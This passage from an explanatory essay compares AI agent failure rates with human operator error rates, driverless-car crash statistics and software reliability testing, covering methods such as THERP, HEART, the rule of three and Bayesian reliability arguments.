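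The seven-month figure is METR's estimate from 2025. The last row uses OpenAI's record on real work, where success on shorter research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Under the half-life model, the failure rate fell by a factor of 1.9 in those seven months. At that pace, it would halve every 7.6 months. The same calculation gives 7.3 months for the four-to-eight-hour tasks, where success rose from 13% to 35%.

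The fastest row assumes that AI is now speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from four months to 2.1. But the four-month figure may already include some of that acceleration, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

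All four rows assume a constant failure rate. If the Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ is right, doubling the horizon cuts the failure rate on short tasks by a factor of only 1.5 rather than 2. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail about 12% of one-hour tasks, compared with 4% under the half-life model. Reducing that 12% to one in a billion would take 45 more doublings of the horizon, or 15 years at four months per doubling.

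The rows also depend on time horizons at very high success rates growing as quickly as those at middling ones. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same speed, with doubling times that Kwa and colleagues estimate at 207 and 204 days. But 80% is less than one nine (90%), and extending the pattern to nine nines goes far beyond anything METR has measured.

The gap could close sooner for dangerous failures than for failures in general, since an operator can remove an agent's most harmful permissions within hours. It could also stop closing, because some failures come from unclear requests and broken tools, and a better model can prevent only some of these. If one request in 10,000 were so badly worded that no reader could tell what it meant, and the agent guessed wrong each time, its failure rate on one-hour tasks would not fall below $10^{-4}$ per hour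 however capable the model became. That rate is ten times SIL 1's limit.

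## Would the error rates of human operators be a fairer yardstick?

Many agents take over work from people, who also fail more often than once in a billion hours. A company that replaces its billing clerks with an agent may therefore care less about whether the agent meets the standard for flight computers than about whether it makes more mistakes than the clerks did. The FAA declines to quantify flight crew errors, but nuclear engineers have estimated operators' error rates since the 1970s.

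### From a task to an error probability

Human error is usually measured by the human error probability, the chance that a person performing a given task gets it wrong. The best-known way to estimate it is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons and energy laboratory. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the method in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and Sandia issued the final version in 1983.

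An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results. In the 1983 tables, an operator following a written list of more than ten steps skips any given step 1% of the time, or 0.3% if the operator ticks off each one. On a list of 12 valves, the operator has an 11% chance of missing at least one without ticking them off and a 3.5% chance with ticking. Extreme stress multiplies an experienced operator's error probability for each step by five, which raises the 3.5% to 17%. Time matters even more. A control-room crew fails to diagnose an unexpected event 10% of the time if it has ten minutes, 1% if it has twenty and 0.1% if it has thirty.

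HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which the British engineer Jeremy Williams published in 1986, is quicker to use. The analyst picks one of nine general kinds of task, each with a nominal error probability $N$, and then chooses from 38 conditions that make errors more likely:

$$\text{HEP} = N \times \prod_i \big((E_i - 1)P_i + 1\big)$$

$E_i$ is the most that condition $i$ can multiply the error rate, and $P_i$ is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly it applies. These are six of the nine kinds of task:

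| Kind of task | Nominal error probability | Suggested range |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Routine, highly practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
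| Setting up or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| Completely familiar and well designed, with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |

Suppose a clerk copies details from reports into a database, a routine task with a nominal error probability of 0.02. Shortage of time can multiply that probability by up to 11, and unfamiliarity by up to 17. If an analyst thinks time shortage applies at 20% strength and unfamiliarity at 10%, the multipliers are 3 and 2.6, and the error probability becomes $0.02 \times 3 \times 2.6 = 0.156$. An analyst who put time shortage at 40% would get 0.26.

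### How far to trust the figures

Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on their own judgement for the numbers in THERP, because few plants had recorded both how often operators performed a step and how often they got it wrong. In the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied whether panels of experts could supply the missing probabilities. For a newer method, the NRC collected data from plants, simulators, laboratory experiments and other industries, but it still used expert judgement.

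In the 1990s, the British researcher Barry Kirwan tested three methods of estimating human error rates, including THERP and HEART. He had 30 practitioners estimate the error rates of 30 tasks whose real rates he knew. Their estimates were within a factor of ten of the real rate 72% of the time, and within a factor of three 38% of the time. For 23 of the 30 practitioners, the correlation between estimated and real rates was statistically significant. These results support using the methods to rank tasks or find which conditions need improving, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that an agent with a 3% error rate is worse than a person with an estimated rate of 2%.

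The methods are also weaker on mistakes in diagnosis and decision-making. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, listed these mistakes, and the situations that provoke them, as unresolved problems for the field. Skipped steps are much easier to tabulate than misunderstandings of a situation. Agents' decisive errors are mostly misunderstandings, such as the unverified assumptions that led to nearly a third of the failed terminal runs described earlier.

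### What an operator's answer to an alarm is worth

Chemical plants use human error probabilities in a simpler form. Engineers there commonly assume that a trained operator's response to an alarm has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 0.1, unless a detailed analysis supports a lower figure. The main process-industry standard, IEC 61511, also limits the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system to a factor of ten, and these systems raise most such alarms.

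In the reactor example from the section on safety integrity levels, an operator who answers an alarm would lower the reliability required of the shutdown function, much as the relief valve did. If the operator brings the pressure down nine times in ten, the shutdown function needs a PFD of only $2 \times 10^{-3}$, which is SIL 2 instead of SIL 3.

The 0.1 has to cover the equipment as well as the person. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the sensor, display and valve alone contribute 0.045 if they belong to an ordinary control system, and 0.024 if they are SIL-rated. That leaves an allowance of about 6% or 8% for operator error. On THERP's figures, an operator with ten minutes to diagnose the problem would have an error rate above both. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises counting only one alarm per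 event as a protection layer in most cases, because the same operator at the same display would have to answer them all.

An agent that answered alarms would use the same sensors and valves, so its target would be the same 6% or 8%, which is far easier to meet than any SIL for the whole function. Human operators offer something in return for this leniency, because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown (*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time*, 2017). An agent that obeyed every alarm would pass the 0.1 test without offering that benefit.

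### One task, done by a model and by people

Companies that run self-driving cars must send US regulators a written account of each crash, and researchers have sorted these accounts both by hand and with a language model. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2,653 of them and fill in fields such as the type of crash. Jang then checked the entries against answers the companies had given separately on the same form. The model never saw these answers. It only read text and used no tools, so it wasn't acting as an agent, but an agent in an insurance office would do similar work.

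HEART gives a rough error rate for a person on each field. The analyst has to judge which kind of task applies, and another analyst might choose differently.

| Question about the crash | Model's error rate | HEART's nominal rate for a person | Kind of task assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it on a public road? | 0.4% | 2% | Routine |
| Did an airbag deploy? | 4.7% | 2% | Routine |
| Which vehicle struck the other? | 13.3% | 9% | Fairly simple, done quickly |
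| What type of crash was it? | 25.6% | 16% | Complex |

The model does better than the human figure on one question and worse on three, but every gap is smaller than a factor of ten, which is the usual accuracy of HEART estimates. A careful person would also make some of the model's errors, because the written accounts sometimes omit facts that the companies entered elsewhere on the form. To learn whether the model or people are more accurate, somebody would have to give people the same reports and score their answers against the same key.

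The model's errors were also biased, which the average does not show. The form showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven. Random errors at the model's overall rate would have missed only three or four of the 26. The companies write the accounts, and the model tended to adopt their version of events even though it was instructed to go by where the vehicles made contact. By the model's answers, the self-driving car hit the other vehicle in 4.1% of crashes, when the true share was 10.7%.

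### The same mistake in every copy

Two workforces with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose a company changes its refund rules and any reader has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the change. If 100 clerks each handle 80 refunds a day, about five will misunderstand it and together make about 400 wrong refunds a day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 or more of them misunderstand is about one in ten million. If 100 copies of one agent do the same work and all read the rule in the same way, there is a 95% chance of no wrong refunds and a 5% chance of 8,000 a day, which also averages 400.

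Clerks aren't fully independent, since the same manager may have trained them all. THERP corrects for this dependence. If a checker working alone would miss 1% of mistakes, the analyst raises that to 6% for low dependence on the first person, 15% for moderate dependence and about 50% for high dependence. These levels were meant for colleagues who work closely together, and a second copy of the same model, given the same instructions, seems unlikely to be less dependent on the first copy than such colleagues are on each other.

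A person's pace also limits the damage. A clerk who misunderstands the rule makes ten wrong refunds an hour, and a colleague may notice before lunch. An agent could make thousands in that time. The two might have the same error rate per refund, so a company comparing them should also count errors per hour and estimate how long each one's errors would go unnoticed. Copies of an agent are easier to correct, because fixing one instruction fixes them all, while clerks who share a misunderstanding have to be found and retrained one at a time.

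### Knowing when to ask

The evidence that people know when a task is beyond them is also mixed. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues in the 1970s, people who said they were certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions were wrong roughly one time in five. Agents also do poorly, and in Rahman and colleagues' software runs they overlooked most of their first mistakes. When Jang added irrelevant sentences to crash reports, the model's answer on whether a reasonable person would have told the police changed in about 18% of cases. Nobody tested human readers with the same edits, so this doesn't show that people would be more consistent.

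Knowing which cases to refer can matter more than the raw error rate. Suppose a clerk would get 40 of 1,000 billing disputes wrong if he handled them all, but he sends the 50 hardest to a supervisor, including 30 of those 40. If the supervisor resolves every referred case correctly, ten errors reach customers. An agent that would get only 30 wrong, but refers 50 cases at random to the same supervisor, lets through about 28. A fair trial would therefore give both the same chance to refer cases and count the mistakes left at the end.

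### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of AI measured against people per unit of exposure. The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments than human drivers in the same places. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87–99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

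Waymo has since updated the figures to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Journals have reviewed the method but not these newer results.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

If city driving averages 20 miles an hour, these rates work out to about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ serious-injury crashes per hour for human drivers and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for Waymo. On the numbers alone, they fall in the SIL 1 and SIL 2 bands respectively. Both rates include crashes that other people caused, so the drivers' own failure rates are lower. Even so, the human rate is thousands of times aviation's $10^{-9}$.

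Much of the work went into making the human figure comparable. The researchers used police reports and mileage from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also counted vehicles rather than crashes, because a company counts each of its own cars that crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so the human rate per million miles is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a company's rate with the first figure would make its cars look nearly twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as they are.

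Many people never report their crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% that police don't hear about. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

An independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, points the same way. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash accounts and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The result rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often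 than people* (2026) notes that the Austin sample was small.

Teoh and colleagues also come closer to measuring the driver's own mistakes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### What the critics dispute

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. The driverless share rose to 44% when the car was carrying passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. The same adjustment would raise Waymo's injury rate from 0.67 to roughly 1.04 per million miles, still about 72% below the human benchmark. This estimate is rough because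 Jang's crashes include other companies' cars and trips with passengers may follow different routes.

Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to any claim about deaths. He told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need about a billion miles to establish its fatality rate, and that most of its miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road. All of its cars run the same driving software, so the others might have made the same choice, whereas a city doesn't take every human driver off its streets when one of them misjudges a flood.

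The human benchmark can also be disputed, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change the present state of the roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It gives the same reason for not comparing itself with taxi drivers. A New York group, Impact NYC, nevertheless claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than the city's for-hire fleet. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. Going by Waymo's own figures, its cars have had only about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, so one or two more would change its rate considerably.

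The choice of benchmark matters just as much for an agent. A hospital that replaced experienced pharmacists with an agent would learn little from the error rate of the general public, and an average over all its pharmacists would include those at the end of a double shift. Pharmacists' usual error rate, including double shifts, is the right comparison if the hospital would otherwise have hired more of them, but not if it is deciding whether the agent is safe enough to use at all. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an argument that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying the patients would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both this argument and the case for driverless cars compelling.

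Most employers today couldn't make a comparison as good as Waymo's. The law requires companies to report driverless crashes, the police keep records of other drivers' crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage, which IIHS says other companies don't. A billing department usually has no record of its clerks' error rate because nobody rechecked the cases that went unchallenged. Before installing an agent, it could create one by mixing the clerks' answers to several hundred past cases with the agent's answers to the same cases and asking reviewers to mark them all without knowing which are the agent's.

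## How much testing would show that an agent meets a target?

A trial on several hundred past cases could show whether a billing department's agent makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. But if the agent makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 cases, a trial of 500 cases would miss it 78% of the time. A team needs more runs to show a lower failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of failing on every run, and its runs are independent. It then passes $n$ runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

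$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of $1-p$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 runs without a failure, a team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the test method, which an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about once in 20 attempts.

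Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 5%.

If a failure does occur, the team has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

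$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures (95% confidence) | Runs needed with one failure (95%) | Runs needed with no failures (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

One failure raises the number of runs by nearly 60%, and two failures roughly double it.

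The team has to decide before testing starts how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, but extends the test to 473 runs if it sees one failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension gives it a second chance.

A test that allows no failures is also hard for a good agent to pass. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. One that fails 0.1% of the time would pass 74% of the time, or 92% if the team had instead planned 473 runs and allowed one failure.

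The same arithmetic explains some figures from earlier sections. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks in a month with no severe failures, that shows only that its severe-failure rate is below 0.03%, three times the one in 10,000 that its error budget allowed. Under IEC 61508's guidance, reused software needs 3,000 clean demands at SIL 3, because the limit is $10^{-3}$ per demand. Showing that a failure rate is below $\lambda$ per hour takes $3/\lambda$ clean hours. For aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, that would be 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

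### Why finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the test

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a test would run before the first failure. The program in their example is allowed to fail on one in every billion ten-hour flights, so its average time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours. A single test unit would take about 1.14 million years to fail. Testing ten thousand units at once would shorten that to 114 years, but they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. After all that time, the testers would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

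Reliability-growth models estimate a program's failure rate from the many failures developers see before it is finished. A team tests the program, fixes the bug behind each failure and tests again. The failure rate usually falls with each fix, so the team fits a curve to it and predicts the rate after the latest fix.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and assumed the trend would continue indefinitely, an assumption that favors the model.

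At ten inputs a second, the flight target is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ failures per input, which the fitted line reaches after the team removes 23 bugs. But the team can't remove a bug until it has caused a failure. Bug 23 would cause one about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, which would take 340,000 years at that rate. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to cause a failure.

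*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) shows the same diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Testing time had grown nearly 12 times, but the estimate had grown less than four times. Frequent bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

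Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for agents. A system that acts rarely needs fewer tests to support a given hourly rate, and testers may be able to run them faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure at their target falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

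Many agents act as rarely as the systems in that exception. Suppose an agent decides once a day whether to shut down a pump, and takes five minutes over each decision. A failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour equals $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per decision, so by the rule of three, the test would need about 125 million decisions without a failure. A thousand copies working in parallel would finish them in 14 months. It would be harder to invent 125 million realistic situations and know the right decision in each.

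### An even chance of doing it again

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit in another way in 1993. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another $t_0$ hours without failing. The argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every failure rate was equally plausible at first, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

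$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The same formula works almost exactly for tasks. An agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, and would need 99,000 failure-free tasks to have a 99% chance.

The answer depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that haven't happened yet, points out that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. Another common prior of this kind, which gives more weight to low failure rates, would put the chance of going as long again without a failure at 71% instead of 50%. With either prior, a few thousand hours of testing would not come close to showing a failure rate of one in a billion.

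These results mean that a system can be more reliable than engineers can show before it enters service. Littlewood points out that recent airliners have had excellent safety records in service, which supports the engineers' earlier judgement that the aircraft were safe. He also doubts that a good development process is enough evidence of reliability by itself, because there is little data on how reliable the software from any given process turns out to be, and such data would describe only the average.

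### Modest targets are within reach

Testing could show whether the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, met its target. According to Littlewood, the plant originally required a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand. The experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it supported only $10^{-3}$, partly because the tests run by then did not represent real demands. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case found that $10^{-3}$ was enough. Engineers later ran the kind of statistical test needed to support a claim of $10^{-4}$. At 99% confidence, that claim requires about 46,000 demands without a failure.

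Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testing enough to support a reliability target has become practical for many small programs. At Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore worked, a test system checked an in-service control program at 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer could in under eight minutes run the 4.61 million cases needed to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability of at most $10^{-6}$ per demand. Checking the answers took most of the time; the control program alone could handle about a million cases per second per core.

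This kind of testing needs an automatic grader and inputs that match real use, and Ashmore doubts that every program allows both. He also agrees that a per-hour requirement is much harder to demonstrate for software that runs continuously, because it would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

Even a rough failure rate can change what engineers decide to fix. In Ashmore's example, an accident happens if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails. The mechanical part fails at a rate of $10^{-2}$ and the third part at $10^{-5}$. Some analysts enter an implausibly low rate for the program, such as $10^{-31}$, which makes the third part look like the weakest point. If the evidence supports only $10^{-2}$ for the program, the pair fails at about $10^{-4}$, ten times as often as the third part, so the engineers should work on the pair first.

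### Driving to a proof

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known application of this arithmetic to AI. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

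Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the company has to see about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, almost the 275 million required, but that requirement applies only to a record with no deaths. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles, and the billion miles that Koopman suggested would allow up to five. The software, maps and traffic also change as the miles add up, so the total covers a series of systems rather than a single one.

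More frequent events are much easier to test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) read from their graph that crashes would need about one million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He thought crashes were the better measure because seat belts and airbags would still keep many driverless car crashes from being fatal.

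An agent's operator could likewise count the deletions that a permission check blocked, which should be far more common than lost databases. The count is a fair guide to the risk only while the check keeps blocking the same share of attempted deletions.

### A perfect score on 26 tasks

If an agent attempts each of a benchmark's 26 tasks five times and all 130 runs succeed, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 2.3%. That bound is two and a half times better than one failure in 17 tasks, but still more than double SIL 2's limit of one failure in 100 demands.

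The 2.3% also assumes that the 130 runs are independent, which they are not. If the agent passes a task once, it is more likely to pass it again. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. If $\rho$ is 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run, so the benchmark contains only 26 pieces of evidence and the limit is about 11%. METR's results for GPT-5 on longer tasks, where it always passed a third and always failed another third, imply a $\rho$ of about 0.67 if it had an even chance on each attempt at the rest. At that value, the 130 runs are worth about 35, and the limit is about 8%.

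The team can't estimate $\rho$ from a perfect score, because every result is the same, so it would have to use results from harder tasks or older versions of the agent. It would be simpler to run 130 different tasks once each, but the team would then learn nothing about how consistent the agent is when it repeats a task.

The 2.3% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after 130 independent clean runs is 1 in 132, or about 0.8%. A company that multiplied its annual number of refunds by 2.3% to forecast its losses would get about three times the expected figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that a cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions when used in a later calculation.

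### Cheap runs and expensive tasks

A team can test an agent much faster than a car or a reactor by running many copies at once. A thousand copies can complete 30,000 runs of a ten-minute task in five hours, which is enough for the last row of the table if no run fails.

But those runs are useful only if the team has 30,000 tasks drawn at random from real use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that making an unrepresentative set larger doesn't help. Developers of image test sets typically choose categories, decide how many pictures each should have and collect whatever is easy to find. Pollsters call a similar method quota sampling, and studies comparing it with good random samples have found clear differences. Image classifiers did much worse on new test sets built by the same procedure as the originals.

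Their evidence comes from pictures, but benchmarks for agents are made in much the same way. Somebody picks the subjects, then writes tasks that a program can score. A random sample of a company's own past requests avoids this problem, as with the hospital's X-rays.

An agent can't send real refunds in a test, so the team has to simulate the payment system, the customer and any other software involved. If the simulated payment system never times out and the simulated customer never gets angry, the team can't learn how the agent behaves when these things happen. Copies run in parallel also share the same dates, model provider and tool versions. A thousand copies running for 35 hours in March accumulate as many hours as the leap-year program described earlier ran before it failed, but none of them runs on 29 February unless the testers change the clock.

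Random sampling also tests too few rare but dangerous cases. Suppose that 1% of billing disputes concern accounts shared by two people, where the agent is most likely to reveal private data. A random sample of 1,000 disputes would include only about ten shared-account disputes. The team could instead test 500 shared-account disputes and 500 others, then weight each group's failure rate by its real frequency. If the agent fails 10 of the first 500 and none of the rest, the estimated overall failure rate is $0.01 \times 0.02$, or 0.02%.

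This gives a good estimate for the dangerous group, but the 500 clean results from ordinary disputes are consistent with a 0.6% failure rate in those disputes, which is 30 times the overall estimate. The method saves runs only if the team has other reasons to believe ordinary disputes are safe.

### What a reliability claim has to specify

Xingyu Zhao explains how to turn such results into a claim about future use. He first distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether to accept a system. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds hard, while an examiner tries to see ordinary driving. A benchmark of difficult tasks is like the lessons. A reliable agent can fail many of the tasks, so its score doesn't estimate how often it will fail in use.

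His example is the billing assistant described near the start of this comparison, which reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, and can recommend passing the case to a person but can't change the account. Its claim has five main parts:

| Part of the claim | In the billing example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The company's customers, with the frequency of each kind of dispute and each language | People apply the result to customers who ask different things |
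| Demand | One conversation, ending in an answer, a referral, the customer giving up or a turn limit | Two assessors count the same conversation differently |
| Failure and grader | Errors of a stated severity; experts mark a sample to calibrate the rules or model that marks the rest | A stricter grader looks like a worse assistant |
| Dependence between runs | Each conversation starts fresh; testers record shared customers, incidents, documents and server conditions | Repeated evidence counts as new evidence |
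| Version | The model, instructions, documents, filters and servers, plus a review date | People rely on old results for a changed service |

The first row also covers wording. Two customers can ask for the same thing in different words. Zhao cites a finding that the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, changed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testing one version of each request therefore isn't enough, and testers have to know which wordings customers use and how often.

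Dependence between test cases matters most when they come from live service. If 200 of 2,000 conversations concern the same faulty invoice run, the assistant will probably handle all 200 well or all 200 badly. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones, and that a calculation that ignores this will look too precise.

The decision rule compares the upper limit of the estimate with the target, 2.5% in the example. The assessors estimate that 1.8% of conversations end in a severe failure, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so they don't accept the assistant. The result doesn't prove that the assistant misses the target either. Zhao made these numbers up, but about 12 severe failures in 670 independent conversations would produce them. The same failure rate over about 1,400 conversations would bring the upper limit below 2.5%, so it may be best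 for the assessors to keep testing. They should plan the extension in advance, for the reason given with the table of runs.

Nobody has tested this framework as a whole, and Zhao wrote it for language-model services, not agents. He says the unit for an agent may be a whole mission. Assessors would have to count harmful side effects even when the final answer is right, and describe the tools, permissions and human help available. An agent's earlier actions can also change the conditions it meets later.

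### Starting again with each version

When engineers fix a program, they lose most of the statistical evidence about it. Littlewood's reason is that a fix may introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault could be. He therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new when safety depends on it, and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. He objects to reliability-growth models for safety systems mainly because they assume that the latest fix worked.

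Under that rule, frequent updates limit how low a failure rate an operator can show from service records. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month and gets a new model every three months completes at most 30,000 tasks on each version. Even if none failed, the operator could not use the service record to claim a failure rate below 0.01%. With 30,000 stored tasks, the operator could repeat that test in hours whenever the model changed.

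Which test evidence remains usable depends on what changed. Zhao separates changes in the service, in its users and in the grader, because each affects a different part of the claim. If only the grader changes, a team that kept the transcripts can regrade them. If customers start asking more often about one kind of dispute, the team can give that kind more weight in the old results, provided it tested enough of those disputes. A new model requires new runs. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions a few months apart.

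Discarding all the evidence from the old version may be too cautious if the new version closely resembles it. Bayesian methods can include some of that evidence in the prior. Zhao cites several papers on this, including one he wrote with Littlewood, Strigini and others on replacing a system with one that people think is better.

A simplified calculation shows how an old version's record can inform the estimate for a new one. Suppose the record supports a failure rate below 0.01%, and the team is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. For the remaining 10%, the team assumes whichever failure rate would give the highest chance of failure on the next task. Before any tests of the new version, that rate is 100%, so the chance of failure on the next task could be about 10%. Each run without a failure makes very high failure rates less plausible. After 300 such runs, the worst remaining case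 gives about a one in 4,300 chance of failure on the next task. A team with no earlier record, which thought every failure rate equally plausible, would get one in 302 from the same runs.

Most of that improvement comes from the team's 90% confidence that the new version is no worse. If the team were only 50% sure, the chance of failure after the same 300 runs could be about one in 1,000. A provider's announcement that a model is better on average is weak evidence for 90% confidence, since a model can improve at coding and get worse at reading invoices. The team's own history is a better guide. If two of the ten updates it has installed made the agent worse, it should start closer to 80%.

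## Can redundancy and fixed limits make a dependable system out of an undependable agent?

Testing can show that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 10,000 if its operator can find 30,000 realistic tasks. Engineers who need a much lower failure rate usually combine parts that are each far less reliable than the system must be, so that the system fails only when several parts fail together.

### Two channels with a shared weakness

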